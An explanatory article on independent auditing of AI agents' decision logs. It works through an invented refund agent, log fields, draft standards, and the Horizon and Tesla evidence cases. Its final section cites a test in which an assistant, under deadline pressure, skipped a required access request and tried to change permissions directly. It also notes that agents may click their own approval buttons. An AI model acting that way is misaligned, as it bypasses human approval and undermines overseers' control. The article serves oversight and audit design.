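# Independent auditing of automated decision logs

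## What is an independent audit of an automated system's decisions?

An independent audit of an automated system's decisions is an examination of the records of what the system decided and did, by someone whom its makers and users do not control. The auditor takes a statement about the system, for instance that a person approves every large payment, and checks whether the records support it. Auditors have examined business computer systems since the mid-1960s, and most of the method predates AI agents. AI adds a problem of volume, because software now makes decisions that no employee looks at one by one, and a problem of evidence, because the company being audited often supplies the log, the program that extracts it and the expert who explains it.

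The audited systems are AI-managed to varying degrees, meaning that software, often an AI agent, makes and carries out decisions with little human involvement in each one. In *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026) compare a procurement agent, which reads invoices, matches them and raises exceptions without human approval between steps, with a classifier, which only scores an application before a human decides. They argue that the classifier needs only a conventional audit of the model. The procurement agent holds credentials, uses tools and acts between human reviews, so an auditor has to examine what it actually did as well as what its model tends to answer.

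### A refund agent and its three logs

In an invented example, a retailer runs an AI agent that handles refunds. When a customer writes in, the agent looks up the order, decides whether to give the money back and, if so, sends a payment instruction. The retailer's written policy, R-4, requires a person to approve any refund above 200 euros before payment. The retailer says its agent follows R-4, and an auditor has to find out whether that is true.

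The software company that built the agent is the vendor. The retailer, which runs the agent for its own purposes, is the operator. One company can be both. The auditor is the person or firm that does the checking, and the audited party is the vendor, the operator or both, depending on whose conduct the audit checks. The distinction matters because, if a large refund went out without approval, the vendor's software may have skipped the approval step or the retailer may have switched it off.

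A log is a file or database to which software adds an entry each time something happens. A decision log is the kind that matters here: it records a system's inputs, decisions and actions, with their times. Three logs bear on R-4:

- The agent's own log covers each step from the customer's message to the payment instruction.
- The approval server, a separate program that the retailer also runs, logs which employee approved which refund, for what amount and when.
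- An outside payment processor logs the money that it sent.

An independent record is a record of the same events written by a party outside the audited party's control. The processor's log is an independent record because the retailer cannot edit it. The approval log is independent of the vendor, but the retailer controls it, so in an audit of the retailer it counts as the retailer's own evidence.

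### Model, agent and harness

A formula that became popular in early 2026 defines an agent as a model plus a harness. *Harness Engineering* (2026), which compares the source code of eleven coding agents, adopts this definition. The model is the learned part. It takes in text or images and produces an output, but it cannot make a payment by itself. The harness is all the other software. According to *Natural-Language Agent Harnesses* (2026), it controls what the model sees, which tools the model may call, where the system keeps its state, how the system recovers from failures and when it stops. For example, the documentation for Claude Code, a widely used programming agent, describes Claude Code as the harness and Claude as the model inside it (cited in *What makes a harness a harness*, 2026).

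In the refund case, the harness passes the customer's message and the order data to the model. The model returns a tool request, such as "pay refund", with an order number and an amount. The harness runs the tool and returns the result to the model. This cycle repeats until the model gives a final answer or the harness ends the run.

The harness usually writes the log as well. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists sending out tool calls and instrumenting every step for logging and debugging among the harness's standard functions. An "agent's own log" is therefore normally a record of the agent made by the harness. It contains the steps that the vendor's programmers chose to capture, in the format they chose.

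### One log entry, field by field

Log formats differ between vendors. The entry below records the payment of a 340-euro refund. Most of its fields come from *Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026), which proposes a common format with twelve required fields. The approval reference and the correlation identifier follow the sample entries in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026).

| Field | Example value | What it is for |
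|---|---|---|
| Record identifier | a-88213 | Distinguishes this entry from all others |
| Time | 12 May 2026, 10:16:43 UTC | Dates the event, by the harness's own clock |
| Agent and version | refund-agent 2.4.1 | Identifies the software that acted |
| Session | s-4410 | Groups the entries of one run |
| Action | Tool call: pay refund | Gives the type of step |
| Arguments | Order 55102; 340.00 euros; original card | Gives the exact content of the request |
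| Approval | ap-519 | Points to an entry on the approval server |
| Correlation identifier | RF-7316 | Links entries about this refund across the three logs |
| Outcome | Success | Separates completed payments from failed or refused ones |
| Phase | After execution | Places the writing of the entry before, during or after the action |
| Recording component | Harness | Identifies the writer of the entry |
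| Previous fingerprint | 9c41…e7 | Carries a short code computed from the entry before, so that later edits show |

An auditor of R-4 needs the arguments more than anything else in the entry, and draft standards do not always ask for them. Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization*, wrote a draft that a working group of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), the body that develops internet standards, has since adopted. The July text from the IETF (2026) sets a minimum of seven items for each system's audit events:

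- the agent's identifier
- the user or system for which it acts
- the tool or resource
- the action, and whether the system authorised it
- the time and a correlation identifier
- the risk assessment behind the decision
- any later withdrawal of permission, with its cause

As Zhao points out, this minimum covers the action but omits the arguments that determine its effect, such as the recipient of an email. A log could meet the minimum with an entry for every refund but omit the amounts, leaving the auditor unable to tell a refund of 20 euros from one of 2,000. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) describes such an action as covered but not recoverable.

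R-4 depends on the phase field because the policy requires approval *before* payment. Sharif argues that an entry written after an action can document what happened but cannot prove that the action had to pass any check first. Someone could approve the 340 euros a minute after the payment, and an entry written after that approval could still cite ap-519. The proposed format forbids a false value in the phase field, but a reader who has only that entry would struggle to detect one.

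It also matters who wrote the entry. In Sharif's format, if the recording component is missing, the reader must assume that the agent recorded itself. In *An Architecture for Auditing AI Agent Delegation and Interactions*, Kuehlewind and Birkholz (2026) accept an agent's record of itself as useful operating data, but not as something a third party can hold the agent to. They propose that the user's side, the agent and the outside service each write their own records, linked by a shared identifier. The service then logs the request as it arrived, regardless of what the agent reported sending. This is why an auditor would want all three refund logs. Kuehlewind and Birkholz concede that their design does not help if the service refuses to record what happened, or if the operators of all the parts collude.

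An auditor also needs to see the entries related to a decision. Nian and colleagues describe an agent that tries to send an email, runs into a policy check, rewrites the message and gets a person's approval on the second attempt. If the log records only the final sending, the auditor cannot tell an ordinary email from one that got around a rule. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) recommends that auditors also see the versions of the policy, the model and the harness in force, the scope of the agent's credentials and any human overrides. Without the policy version, an auditor might judge a March payment by a rule that the retailer introduced in April.

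### Audits, monitoring and tests before release

People use the word "audit" loosely. Diakopoulos (2026), in *Auditing AI Behavior*, starts from a broad definition in a recent book by the Marquand House Collective, under which an audit is a rigorous and systematic evaluation of the claims, expectations or standards that apply to an AI system. Diakopoulos then sorts audits by four questions:

- **Who** does it: a unit inside the organisation or an outsider.
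- **What** it examines: the governance around a system, the model itself or the application in use.
- **How** it proceeds: by comparing inputs with outputs, reading code, collecting data that users donate, or interviewing people.
- **When** it happens: before deployment or after it, and if after, in response to an incident, at intervals or continuously.

Under this scheme, a test before release can be an audit. From here on, "audit" has the narrower meaning of checking stated claims against evidence after the fact. In an audit of the refund log, an outsider examines an application after deployment through its records.

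Testing an agent before release does not establish what it did in service. If the retailer runs trial conversations and the agent asks for approval every time the amount exceeds 200 euros, that is good reason to expect the same behaviour after release. But the model, the tools or the settings may have been different on 12 May. Zhao separates evidence by when it is created: the configuration before a run, the steps so far during a run, and the record of the finished run. The configuration can show what an agent was able to do, but the auditor needs the record of the run to establish what it did.

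Live monitoring is meant to catch problems while the system is working, and sometimes to stop them. For example, a monitor might block a 340-euro payment that lacks an approval. Nian and colleagues argue that audits are needed even when blocking works well, because a blocked action still needs an explanation, an allowed one still needs a trace, and when a person overrides a block, someone will later want to know who did it and why. The same software can support both monitoring and auditing. They tested their own tool, which intercepts an agent's calls before execution and writes a signed record of each. It added a median of 8.3 milliseconds per call over 1,000 calls, which is very little compared with the seconds a model may take to respond. This is evidence only that recording adds little delay, since, as they acknowledge, they have not yet carried out a complete audit of a deployed system.

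Whether an audit can succeed depends on how the system was built. Auditability is the property that authorised people can reconstruct and verify an agent's decisions and actions, both during a run and afterwards. Nian and colleagues distinguish it from auditing, the work of reconstruction and checking, and from accountability, the goal of determining whether a system complied and who was responsible if it did not. *Can AI be Auditable?* (2025) widens the property to include organisational arrangements, such as whether outsiders can access the data. Good behaviour does not make a system auditable. If the refund agent never broke R-4 but its harness failed to log amounts, the retailer could not demonstrate compliance from the agent's log. Some laws require operators to keep logs, but those logs can still lack a field that the audit needs.

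An audit does not fix problems by itself. Diakopoulos stresses that audits produce information, which regulators, courts, customers or the company's own managers must then understand and use.

### Three kinds of independence

An audit can have an independent auditor, independent access to records or independent tools, and it can have any one of these without the others.

An auditor's independence depends on who appoints, pays and can dismiss the person or firm doing the audit. Ghanem and Al-Bander grade it from 0 to 3. At level 0, a team reviews its own work. At level 1, another team in the same reporting line reviews it. At level 2, the audited party pays an outside firm, which is how most third-party audits of algorithms work today. At level 3, someone other than the audited party appoints and pays the auditor, who has enforceable rights of access. Diakopoulos suggests that a product team's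 review of its own product should hardly be called an audit, and that "evaluation" or "assurance" would fit better.

Independence of access concerns how the auditor gets the records. If the retailer exports a month of refunds and emails the file, it has chosen what the auditor sees. The auditor can avoid this by getting the log directly from the payment processor. Ghanem and Al-Bander distinguish wide access from sound evidence, because an auditor with free access to a company's systems may still be reading files that the company could have altered.

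Independence of tools concerns the software between the records and the auditor. This includes the program that exports the log, the dashboard that displays it, the script that recalculates the decisions and, increasingly, an AI model that reads the entries. An honest outside firm may have the right to see the whole agent log but read it through the vendor's dashboard. If the dashboard leaves out refunds that the agent paid on the second attempt, the firm will unknowingly report on incomplete records.

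Ghanem and Al-Bander use the term "substrate" to cover the model family, the training data used for alignment, the tools and connectors, the guardrails and the hosting. An AI auditor that shares these components with the system it audits tends to share that system's faults. They grade an audit on the auditor's independence, the separateness of the substrate and the evidence's resistance to alteration, and the lowest of these three grades becomes the overall grade. A fully independent firm therefore still gets a low overall grade if its AI auditor shares its entire substrate with the system it examines. This rule is severe, since a shared component may do little harm in some audits, but it prevents a firm's good reputation from hiding a weakness in its method.

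Professional codes already regulate the independence of auditors as people and firms, but the main subject here is tools. As a modest first step, *When Agents Act Unwatched* advises anyone who uses the word "verified" to state who or what did the checking, where the evidence came from, how the checker is separate from the system that acted, and what rule determines when to stop checking.

### The stages of a full audit

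For the refund agent, a full audit would run as follows.

1. **Fix the claim.** Turn "we follow R-4" into an auditable claim, with the policy, scope, required records and decision rule settled before anyone looks at the evidence.
2. **Obtain the records.** Get all three logs for the period.
3. **Check their integrity.** Find out whether anyone has changed entries since the software wrote them.
4. **Order the events.** Put approvals and payments on one timeline.
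5. **Retest the decisions.** Apply R-4 afresh to the recorded amounts, with a script that the vendor did not write.
6. **Compare with independent records.** Match the agent's log against the processor's payments, in both directions.
7. **Report.** State what the records support, what they contradict and what they leave open.

The first stage can take longer than it looks because the policy may need interpreting. If the agent pays back 340 euros as two refunds of 170 on the same order, R-4 read literally never applies, so someone has to decide beforehand whether the rule covers each payment or the order's total. The comparison in stage six can find payments that never entered the agent's log. Such a payment leaves no altered entry for the integrity check to find and no recorded amount for the script to retest, so the auditor will find it only by starting from the processor's list and looking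 for each refund in the log.

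## Why should auditors not rely on the vendor's own tools?

A fault in the vendor's extraction tool, even an unintentional one, affects every later stage of the audit, and the delivered file may still look normal. This happened for years with a British accounting system that contained no AI, and something similar happened with the crash data from a Tesla. In both cases, the people who needed the records had to request them from the company that built the system.

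### Horizon: from a sealed archive to a spreadsheet

The British Post Office kept its branch accounts on Horizon, a system that its vendor, Fujitsu, supplied and ran. When Horizon made it appear that money was missing from a branch, the Post Office often prosecuted the subpostmaster who managed it. More than 700 branch managers were convicted between 1999 and 2015, according to Rowe, in *Police 'focussing on 15 suspects' in Post Office Horizon scandal probe*. Like outside auditors, the subpostmasters needed to find out whether the system was right, but they were also the accused.

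On paper, Fujitsu's records were well protected. Patterson (2023) described the protections to a public inquiry on the company's behalf in *Third Corporate Statement of Fujitsu Services Limited*. The 1999 contract required Fujitsu to keep an audit trail of all transactions and events, and to secure it so that nobody could alter or delete it. When Fujitsu wrote data to tape, it calculated a checksum, or fingerprint, of the data, stored the checksum in a separate database, and recalculated it when the data was retrieved.

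What reached the courts was an extract. The Post Office would send Fujitsu an "audit record query" for one branch and a range of dates. Under the 2005 procedure, a Fujitsu analyst then:

1. found the relevant files in the archive and copied them to an audit server
2. rebuilt the branch's message store, the detailed record of what its counters had sent
3. picked out certain fields with a query tool called RQuery, usually ten of them, such as the user, the time, the product and the sales value
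4. exported those fields to an Excel spreadsheet and burned it to a CD
5. posted the CD to the Post Office.

The checksum covered the data only until it left the archive. After that, a correct result depended on the analyst, the software and whichever colleague checked the disc.

One such spreadsheet went to Lee Castleton, a subpostmaster whom the Post Office sued over a shortfall of about £25,000 and who went bankrupt. The inquiry asked Fujitsu for the original files behind one day of the spreadsheet, 2 February 2004. Fujitsu no longer had them because its archive now goes back only to about June 2007, so nobody can check that day's entries against their source. At a hearing in January 2024, Patterson called the spreadsheet a simple Excel file "which tells you not very much" (Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry, 2024). He also accepted that a subpostmaster could not tell from the extracted data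 alone whether Horizon was working properly at a branch.

### How the extracts went wrong

In 2003 a Fujitsu analyst answered three requests about the Forest Gate branch in London. For one, she retrieved 31 days of data as a single task. The data exceeded the space available on the audit server, which randomly dropped 11,135 entries across 10 of the days. Another of her files lacked 235 entries because she had not confirmed that the data ran to an end-of-day log-off. In her witness statement, she nevertheless described the information as being exactly as the archive held it, apart from possible filtering. A file for the Urmston branch had similar omissions.

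Fujitsu found the omissions in May 2004 only because its original witness could not attend the trial and a colleague reran the extractions. Patterson agreed at the hearing that the discovery was chance. Fujitsu then checked requests for 16 other branches and found no discrepancies, which suggests that the omissions were not routine.

The lock events of 2007 and 2008 affected an earlier step, when Horizon recorded the transactions. In the evening, an end-of-day program locked the branch's message store for about 30 seconds. Any other program that tried to write an entry during the lock timed out after ten seconds. Horizon then discarded the entry without warning the clerk and showed the operation as complete. The failure left a trace in a separate event log, but Fujitsu's analysts did not routinely check event logs when they answered requests.

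A branch reported the problem in December 2007. Fujitsu decided not to repair it because it was rare, changed its mind the following September, and told the Post Office in January 2009. It had drafted a warning for its standard witness statement, but a Post Office casework manager asked for "Business As Usual", without the extra paragraphs. Fujitsu then checked 195 requests from the affected period, found 27 instances of concern, and concluded that none had altered a branch's transactions or balances. That conclusion may well be correct, but Patterson describes the check as entirely Fujitsu's own work. The revised standard statement still did not mention the fault.

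Horizon sometimes saved the same transaction to the archive twice, because its engineers preferred duplicates to missing records. The old retrieval program removed the duplicates before it produced a spreadsheet, but its replacement, introduced in January 2010, did not. That June, an analyst found duplicates in about a third of the files made with the new program. Some of those files were evidence in live prosecutions, including that of Seema Misra, the subpostmaster at West Byfleet. Every message had a sequence number that would have revealed the duplicates, but the spreadsheets omitted it.

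Duplicates appeared again in 2016, this time because someone had manually entered two paths to the same folder in a configuration file, so the system copied the files twice.

The records also had gaps. Until 2010 Fujitsu kept parallel archives in Bootle and Wigan, and the program that filled them sometimes failed at one site. When an analyst found a break in the sequence numbers, they had to run the query against the other archive to get a complete answer. Fujitsu told the Post Office in 2022 that it knew of no gap that remained after an analyst had used both archives, though it acknowledged in internal notes that this step depended on the operator and was open to human error. But in August 2000 tapes had failed at both sites and a courier had then lost one of them, so just under a day of records was permanently lost. Fujitsu discovered the break nine months later, when it tried to answer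 a request.

Fujitsu's fault records include other problems that the company had not investigated in detail by 2023. In one, a filter returned one day less data than the analyst had asked for. In another, the extracts failed to identify transactions that a clerk had reversed.

Fujitsu staff also filtered the data by hand. In The Independent's *Fujitsu staff feared mistakes being made as Post Office used ‘manipulated’ data*, John Simpkins, a team leader in Fujitsu's support centre, describes how his team removed events before the data went to the Post Office. The team refused to continue at some point after January 2011. Simpkins said it would be hard to justify every choice in court when there might be 10,000 events, and that a fault that seemed harmless at the time could later prove to affect the accounts. The template witness statement did not mention this filtering, and Patterson accepted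 that such a statement would be misleading.

Fujitsu has identified about 2,400 requests since November 2002. It has not checked them for the known faults, so the number of affected files is unknown. Several faults existed only in certain periods, so they could not have affected every request, but Patterson cautioned that the list of faults might be incomplete.

In January 2024 the inquiry heard of another fault, this time in evidence for a current appeal. *Post Office given ‘unreliable’ audit data in Court of Appeal case* (Payne, 2024) reports that a spreadsheet for the Apex Corner branch in London, found to be inaccurate in August 2023, lacked 13 transactions from 2008. A technical problem had stopped Horizon from copying them, and Fujitsu staff inserted them remotely a month later, too late for the normal audit data to include them. The subpostmaster had kept a report of giro cheques that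 listed all 13. Gerald Barnes, the Fujitsu developer who had written the repair for the 2010 duplicates, called the error "a completely new issue to me" and thought it highly likely that it would have stayed hidden without that report.

The inquiry has not yet published its full findings on this. Its first volume, published in July 2025, covered the human impact and compensation, but in it the inquiry already accused the Post Office of having "maintained the fiction that its data was always accurate", according to The Independent's *First Post Office inquiry report stops short of attributing blame*. The inquiry's chair, Williams (2026), wrote in July in *Progress Update from Sir Wyn Williams* that the other five volumes would appear together and were still some months away. Rowe, writing after that update, also describes the final report as still to come. For now, the detail about the extracts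 comes mainly from Fujitsu's own documents and witnesses, which are persuasive when the company admits a fault but less so when it clears itself.

### Benavides v. Tesla: the missing snapshot

On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S through Key Largo, Florida, with its Autopilot driver-assistance system on. He looked away to find a dropped phone, went through an intersection at about 62 mph and hit a parked vehicle. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was standing beside the parked vehicle, and severely injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. Angulo and the Benavides family sued Tesla.

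They wanted the "collision snapshot", data on what the car's cameras had detected before impact. In *Tesla said it didn't have key data in a fatal crash*, Thadani and Siddiqui reconstructed the snapshot's history from court records and interviews. Right after the crash, the car sent the snapshot to Tesla's servers, received an automatic confirmation and marked its own copy for deletion, which was standard practice for Teslas.

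About two months later, a police investigator took two of the car's computers to a Tesla service centre for a meeting arranged by one of Tesla's lawyers. One computer ran the central screen, and the other, the Autopilot unit, held the snapshot. A technician worked mainly on the screen computer, copied some data to the investigator's thumb drive and told him the data was corrupted. The technician later swore that he had never switched on the Autopilot unit. Tesla withdrew that testimony after it found evidence that the unit had transmitted data during the visit.

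The investigator could not tell from the thumb drive that he lacked the most important file. The vendor had extracted the data itself and described the extraction as "corrupted", and the investigator had no other way to get the data.

By 2024 the plaintiffs were preparing to go to trial without the snapshot. As a last attempt, they got the computers back from the police and brought in a hacker, known online as greentheonly, who had spent years recovering data from damaged Teslas. Tesla proposed switching on the Autopilot unit to check its contents. The hacker objected because start-up could trigger an update and overwrite the evidence. After long negotiations, he worked instead from a forensic copy, an exact duplicate of the unit's data. Within minutes, more than five years after the crash, he found the data marked for deletion and confirmation that Tesla had received the snapshot.

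The recovered data showed that the system had detected a vehicle about 170 feet ahead and a pedestrian at about 116 feet. Both sides used the data at trial. The plaintiffs argued that the car had failed to warn McGee that the road was ending, while Tesla argued that an attentive driver would have had time to react.

In August 2025 the jury found Tesla 33% responsible. According to Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026), the jury awarded $19.5 million to the Benavides estate, $23.1 million to Angulo and $200 million in punitive damages, for a reported total of $243 million. Judge Beth Bloom refused to overturn the verdict in February 2026.

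Tesla describes the missing data as an innocent failure. Its lawyer, Joel Smith, told the jury that the company had thought it didn't have the snapshot, then found that it did. He told Thadani and Siddiqui that Tesla had been "clumsy" but had done nothing improper. He also argued that the data helped Tesla's case, so the company had no motive to hide it. The plaintiffs' lawyers think there were too many mishaps for the failure to be innocent. A Tesla engineering manager had testified that someone at the company probably deleted the copy on its servers, which is hard to reconcile with Tesla's later statement that it had the data there all along.

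Thadani and Siddiqui report that Bloom ordered Tesla to reimburse the plaintiffs for the cost of retrieving the data but did not find sufficient evidence of intent. The case therefore does little to show that vendors hide records, but it is good evidence that a vendor can fail to produce a record its own system confirmed receiving, and that an outsider working from a copy can find it.

The verdict may not stand. In September 2026 the plaintiffs asked the federal appeals court for the Eleventh Circuit to uphold it (Curley, 2026, *Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict*). In November Tesla urged the court to vacate it, arguing that McGee's recklessness, and no defect in the car, caused the crash (Curley, 2026, *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict*). The appeal's outcome would not change how the snapshot went missing or how the hacker found it.

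### Why later tests do not catch the fault

An auditor who relies on the vendor's extraction tool wants to test the complete log but can test only the extract. If the tool produces the same extract from a log that contains policy breaches and a log that contains none, no test of the extract can tell the two logs apart, however well designed the test is.

Suppose the refund agent paid 1,000 refunds above 200 euros in May. It paid 960 at the first attempt, all with approval, and 40 after a retry, 12 of them without approval. The vendor wrote its export program before adding retries to the agent, so the program exports only first attempts. The auditor runs a script on all 960 exported refunds and finds no breaches of R-4, missing the 12 among the refunds paid after a retry.

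More testing of the exported file would not help, because the auditor has already tested every entry in it and a second expert would reach the same result. An integrity check on the stored log would pass, because nobody altered that log. If each exported entry included a fingerprint of the previous entry, the auditor could see the breaks, but an export can omit that field, just as Fujitsu's spreadsheets omitted the sequence number.

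Running the export again does not help either. In 2010, while explaining the duplicates, Fujitsu prepared a witness statement with the assurance that re-running the audit process would "always produce the same result". Gareth Jenkins, a senior Fujitsu engineer, signed a version for the Misra case. Even if the assurance was true, it did not rule out a fault in the retrieval program, because a program that leaves out the same 40 refunds every time also produces the same result. The Forest Gate rerun worked because the second analyst did not repeat the first one's mistakes.

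These problems can arise without dishonesty. A storage limit caused one of the Horizon faults, a software upgrade another and a hand-edited file a third. Retries, timeouts and late corrections strain the software that records and exports events, and an agent is also most likely to skip a step during them. An export that is 96% complete can therefore omit every breach, as it does in the refund example.

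A vendor's interests can also delay disclosure even when nobody lies. After the duplicates came to light, a Fujitsu commercial director wrote that he did not want to tell the Post Office that it could not rely on branch figures, because he feared that doing so might delay acceptance of the new version of Horizon. Jenkins wrote the same day that Fujitsu needed to tell the Post Office as soon as possible, and the company did so five days later. The Post Office did not learn of the 2008 lock events for about a year, and Patterson could not explain why.

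Deliberate filtering would be worse, because a vendor that knows the audit's decision rule could remove exactly the entries that violate it. But an auditor can want a separate tool without suspecting this, and it is probably easier to ask for one without accusing the vendor.

Independent extraction could have given the subpostmasters only limited help. It should have caught the dropped entries at Forest Gate and the duplicates of 2010, since the archive held the right information. It could not have restored an entry that Horizon discarded during a lock, though an auditor with the raw event log might have seen that something had failed. At Apex Corner, the transactions were missing from the normal audit data, and only the subpostmaster's own report exposed the omission. For the refund agent, the payment processor's list would serve the same purpose, because it would show 1,000 payments where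 the export shows 960.

### The case for letting the vendor do it

The vendor usually knows the format best, and an outsider who extracts the data without the vendor's help can badly misinterpret it. For example, when a customer posted several identical items and the clerk entered the quantity, Horizon could print a label for each one and record each as a separate transaction. These genuine sales looked exactly like duplicates in the extract. An outsider who deleted every repeated line would have removed real sales from the branch's accounts and perhaps created a false discrepancy. Jenkins identified the pattern within a day or so and checked it with a colleague.

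Other features of Horizon could also have misled a newcomer. Data missing from the Bootle archive might still be in Wigan's. Retrieving one month's entries required files from after the end of the month, because the system sometimes collected entries late. Fujitsu also had a security reason to restrict extraction to named staff at dedicated workstations, because each additional person with access could leak or damage the archive.

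These are good reasons to involve the vendor, but they do not show that it should control the extraction. Jenkins could tell real sales from duplicates because the raw data contained fields that the spreadsheet lacked. An outsider with the raw files and a written explanation of those fields could have done the same. The vendor can supply a description of every field, a list of known faults and a history of changes to its software, and its engineers can answer questions about anything odd the auditor finds. A list of known faults would have been more useful to a subpostmaster than another assurance that the archive was secure. Fujitsu kept such a list, the Known Error Log, but its procedure for answering requests did not include checking the log, and Patterson could not say why.

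Auditors can also address security concerns by working from a read-only copy instead of the live system. The vendor can watch the auditor or an agreed third party make the copy. In *Benavides*, the two sides negotiated terms under which the hacker examined the data himself. Tesla could still use its expertise, because its lawyers were free to challenge his reading of the data in court.

The auditor's extraction tool may also have faults, but they are unlikely to be the same as the vendor's if the auditor writes the tool from the documentation and does not adapt the vendor's code. So it makes sense to run both tools. If the vendor's export contains 960 refunds and the auditor's contains 1,000, the two sides have 40 specific entries to discuss, and the vendor's engineers may be right about some of them. If the counts agree, the auditor has more reason to rely on either file, though both tools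 could still reproduce an error in the documentation. Fujitsu's written procedure, for instance, did not mention the filtering that its support staff carried out.

If a separate tool would cost too much for a small audit, the auditor can at least choose a few days, obtain the raw files for them, and compare those files with the export. Fujitsu's comparison of two extractions in 2004 took about four days and exposed thousands of missing entries.

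All of this requires outsiders to have access to the raw data. Greentheonly told Thadani and Siddiqui that Tesla has since tightened access to its crash data, and that he would not be able to extract the data if the same accident happened today.

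## Which claims can the records settle?

Even with a full copy of the raw logs, an auditor may be unable to tell whether a company's statement about its system is true. The statement may be too vague to test, or the only relevant record may come from the company itself. Zhao works out which statements an auditor can settle and from which records. Zhao also proves that an auditor can never confirm some statements, however well the company protects its log.

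### Turning a statement into an auditable claim

In Zhao's example, a firm runs an AI agent that summarises the documents in a case folder and emails them. The firm states that "a person approves every external email". This leaves open whether a short reply without an attachment counts, whether one approval can cover ten emails, which months the statement covers and where an approval would be recorded. The claim becomes auditable once the auditor and the firm have agreed on four elements, provided that the auditor can obtain the records. The table gives them for the email claim and a similar refund claim.

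| Element | Email claim | Refund claim |
|---|---|---|
| Policy and version | P-7, version 3: each external email with an attachment must fall within a grant that names the recipient and the file, and a signed-in person must approve the grant before sending | R-4, as in force in May: a person must approve refunds that total more than 200 euros on one order, before payment |
| Actions and period | Emails with an attachment that the agent sent outside the firm, 1–31 March 2026 | Refunds that the agent paid through the processor, 1–31 May 2026 |
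| Records and their writers | Agent log (the agent); grant log (the authorisation server); delivery log (the mail gateway) | Agent log (the harness); approval log (the approval server); payment list (the processor) |
| Decision rule | The three verdicts below, with the delivery log as evidence that no email is missing | The same verdicts, with the payment list as evidence that no refund is missing |

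A grant is a permission that the authorisation server, a program separate from the agent, issues and logs. Every external email must pass through the mail gateway, a server that computes a fingerprint of each attachment. The auditor can use this fingerprint to check that the file that left the firm is the one someone approved.

The rewritten email claim is narrower than the firm's statement. It leaves out emails without attachments, allows one approval for a batch of documents, and covers only one version of the policy. A firm whose March emails pass this test has not shown that a person approves every external email, and should stop claiming that one does.

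The decision rule allows three verdicts:

- **Contradicted:** the records establish that at least one authentic action within the scope broke the policy. If the breach consists of something missing, such as a grant, the log that should contain it must be complete for the relevant period.
- **Supported:** there is evidence that the records captured every action within the scope, and each action complied.
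- **Undecidable:** neither of the above. The auditor then names the record that is missing.

An auditor can't use logs to settle the claim "Our agent is safe" because it doesn't specify a policy, period or record. "The deployed agent is the one we documented" is much easier to settle, because the auditor can compare the identifiers of the model, tools and approval settings in the run records with the documented versions.

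Zhao adapted the four elements from professional assurance, the branch of auditing that covers statements other than past accounts. The international standard for this work, IAASB's *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2013), allows practitioners to accept a job only if they expect to obtain the evidence and the criteria are suitable. Suitable criteria are relevant, complete, reliable, neutral and understandable. ICAEW, a British accountancy body, explains that reliable criteria let similarly qualified practitioners reach reasonably consistent results. The claim "A person approves large refunds" would fail the reliability test because two auditors could disagree about what "large" means.

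The standard also bars a practitioner from switching to a weaker kind of engagement because they cannot find enough evidence for a strong conclusion. Fixing a claim in advance similarly stops a retailer from deciding what counts as a refund after the auditor has found one that lacked approval.

### The email claim in five states of the evidence

Zhao follows the March claim through five states, A to E, each with different evidence. The records are constructed for teaching, and Zhao did not run an agent to produce them.

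In State A, the auditor has only the agent's configuration. It allows the agent to email any outside address, although the agent's task involves only one outside lawyer. The approval step is on. The auditor cannot settle the March claim, because a configuration contains no emails.

State B adds records for one email, tx-19. The agent's log lists a grant, g-5531. The authorisation server logged a user's approval of that grant at 10:02:11 on 4 March, for the same recipient and attachment. The gateway logged the delivery four seconds later, with a matching fingerprint. This email complied with P-7, but supporting the claim would require matching records for every other delivery in March.

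Email tx-23, in State C, went to an outside press address on 6 March, and the gateway logged the delivery. The agent's log contains a confirmation from the agent's own chat window, under a user's account, but no reference to a grant. The server's log is complete for the period in which the server could have issued a grant, and it contains none that covers this email. This email alone contradicts the March claim, even if all the others complied.

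In State D, the agent's entry for email tx-31 has neither a grant nor a correlation identifier, and the firm lost the server's log for that hour in a storage migration. A grant may have existed, so reporting a breach would be an error. The auditor instead gives the email a verdict of undecidable and reports the lost log as a separate failure of record-keeping. The same problem arises more generally when a log's format omits a field. Nian and colleagues prove that a policy that depends on a field is undecidable if none of the relevant entries contains that field, however many entries there are.

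Zhao leaves open who should bear the uncertainty when a record lacks the needed information. There is a good case for placing it on the party responsible for keeping the record, since otherwise an operator with poor logs would be safer from a finding than one with good logs. An auditor can do this without guessing about tx-31 by adding a second claim, that the firm kept its grant log for all of March, which State D contradicts.

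In State E, an agent's log passes every signature and fingerprint check. The log lists three emails with attachments, but the gateway recorded four from the agent's account. The agent may have sent the fourth by a route its log does not cover, the log may have dropped the entry, or a person may have used the account. Who sent the fourth email is undecidable without another record that identifies the sender, such as the gateway's identifier for the program that connected to it.

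### Logged confirmations and recorded authorisations

State C depends on the difference between a confirmation and a recorded authorisation. A confirmation is a log entry, usually written by the agent's own software, recording that someone clicked "yes" in the agent's interface. A recorded authorisation is an entry on a separate server recording that a signed-in person approved a particular action before it happened.

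The IETF draft on agent authorisation (Kasselman, 2026) states that confirmations in an agent's interface "do not by themselves constitute authorization" and also requires a grant from the authorisation server. The server could, for instance, notify the person's phone so that they answer outside the agent's interface. The draft acknowledges that approvals in the middle of a task may need more design work. It also leaves each organisation to write its own policy, so tx-23 breaches the organisation's own rule, P-7.

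The draft builds on OAuth, the common standard for delegated access, which also lets an agent obtain a grant on its own behalf, with no person involved. P-7 excludes such grants, and an auditor who counted every grant as an approval would wrongly include them.

A recorded confirmation may not show that a person approved an action, because the agent may be able to produce the confirmation itself. Biometric Update's *A verified user doesn’t give an AI agent unlimited authority*, an opinion article, describes a test of an assistant that could file access requests. When the assistant was told that a deadline was near and the person in charge was away, it skipped the request and tried to change the permissions directly. The article argues that a confirmation is worthless if the agent can click its own approve button, and that risky actions should require something the agent cannot produce, such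 as a tap on a passkey. Purchases raise the same issue. According to Fortune (2026), matching the user, provider and agent across records leads investigators to the transaction, but they still need evidence that the user authorized that task.

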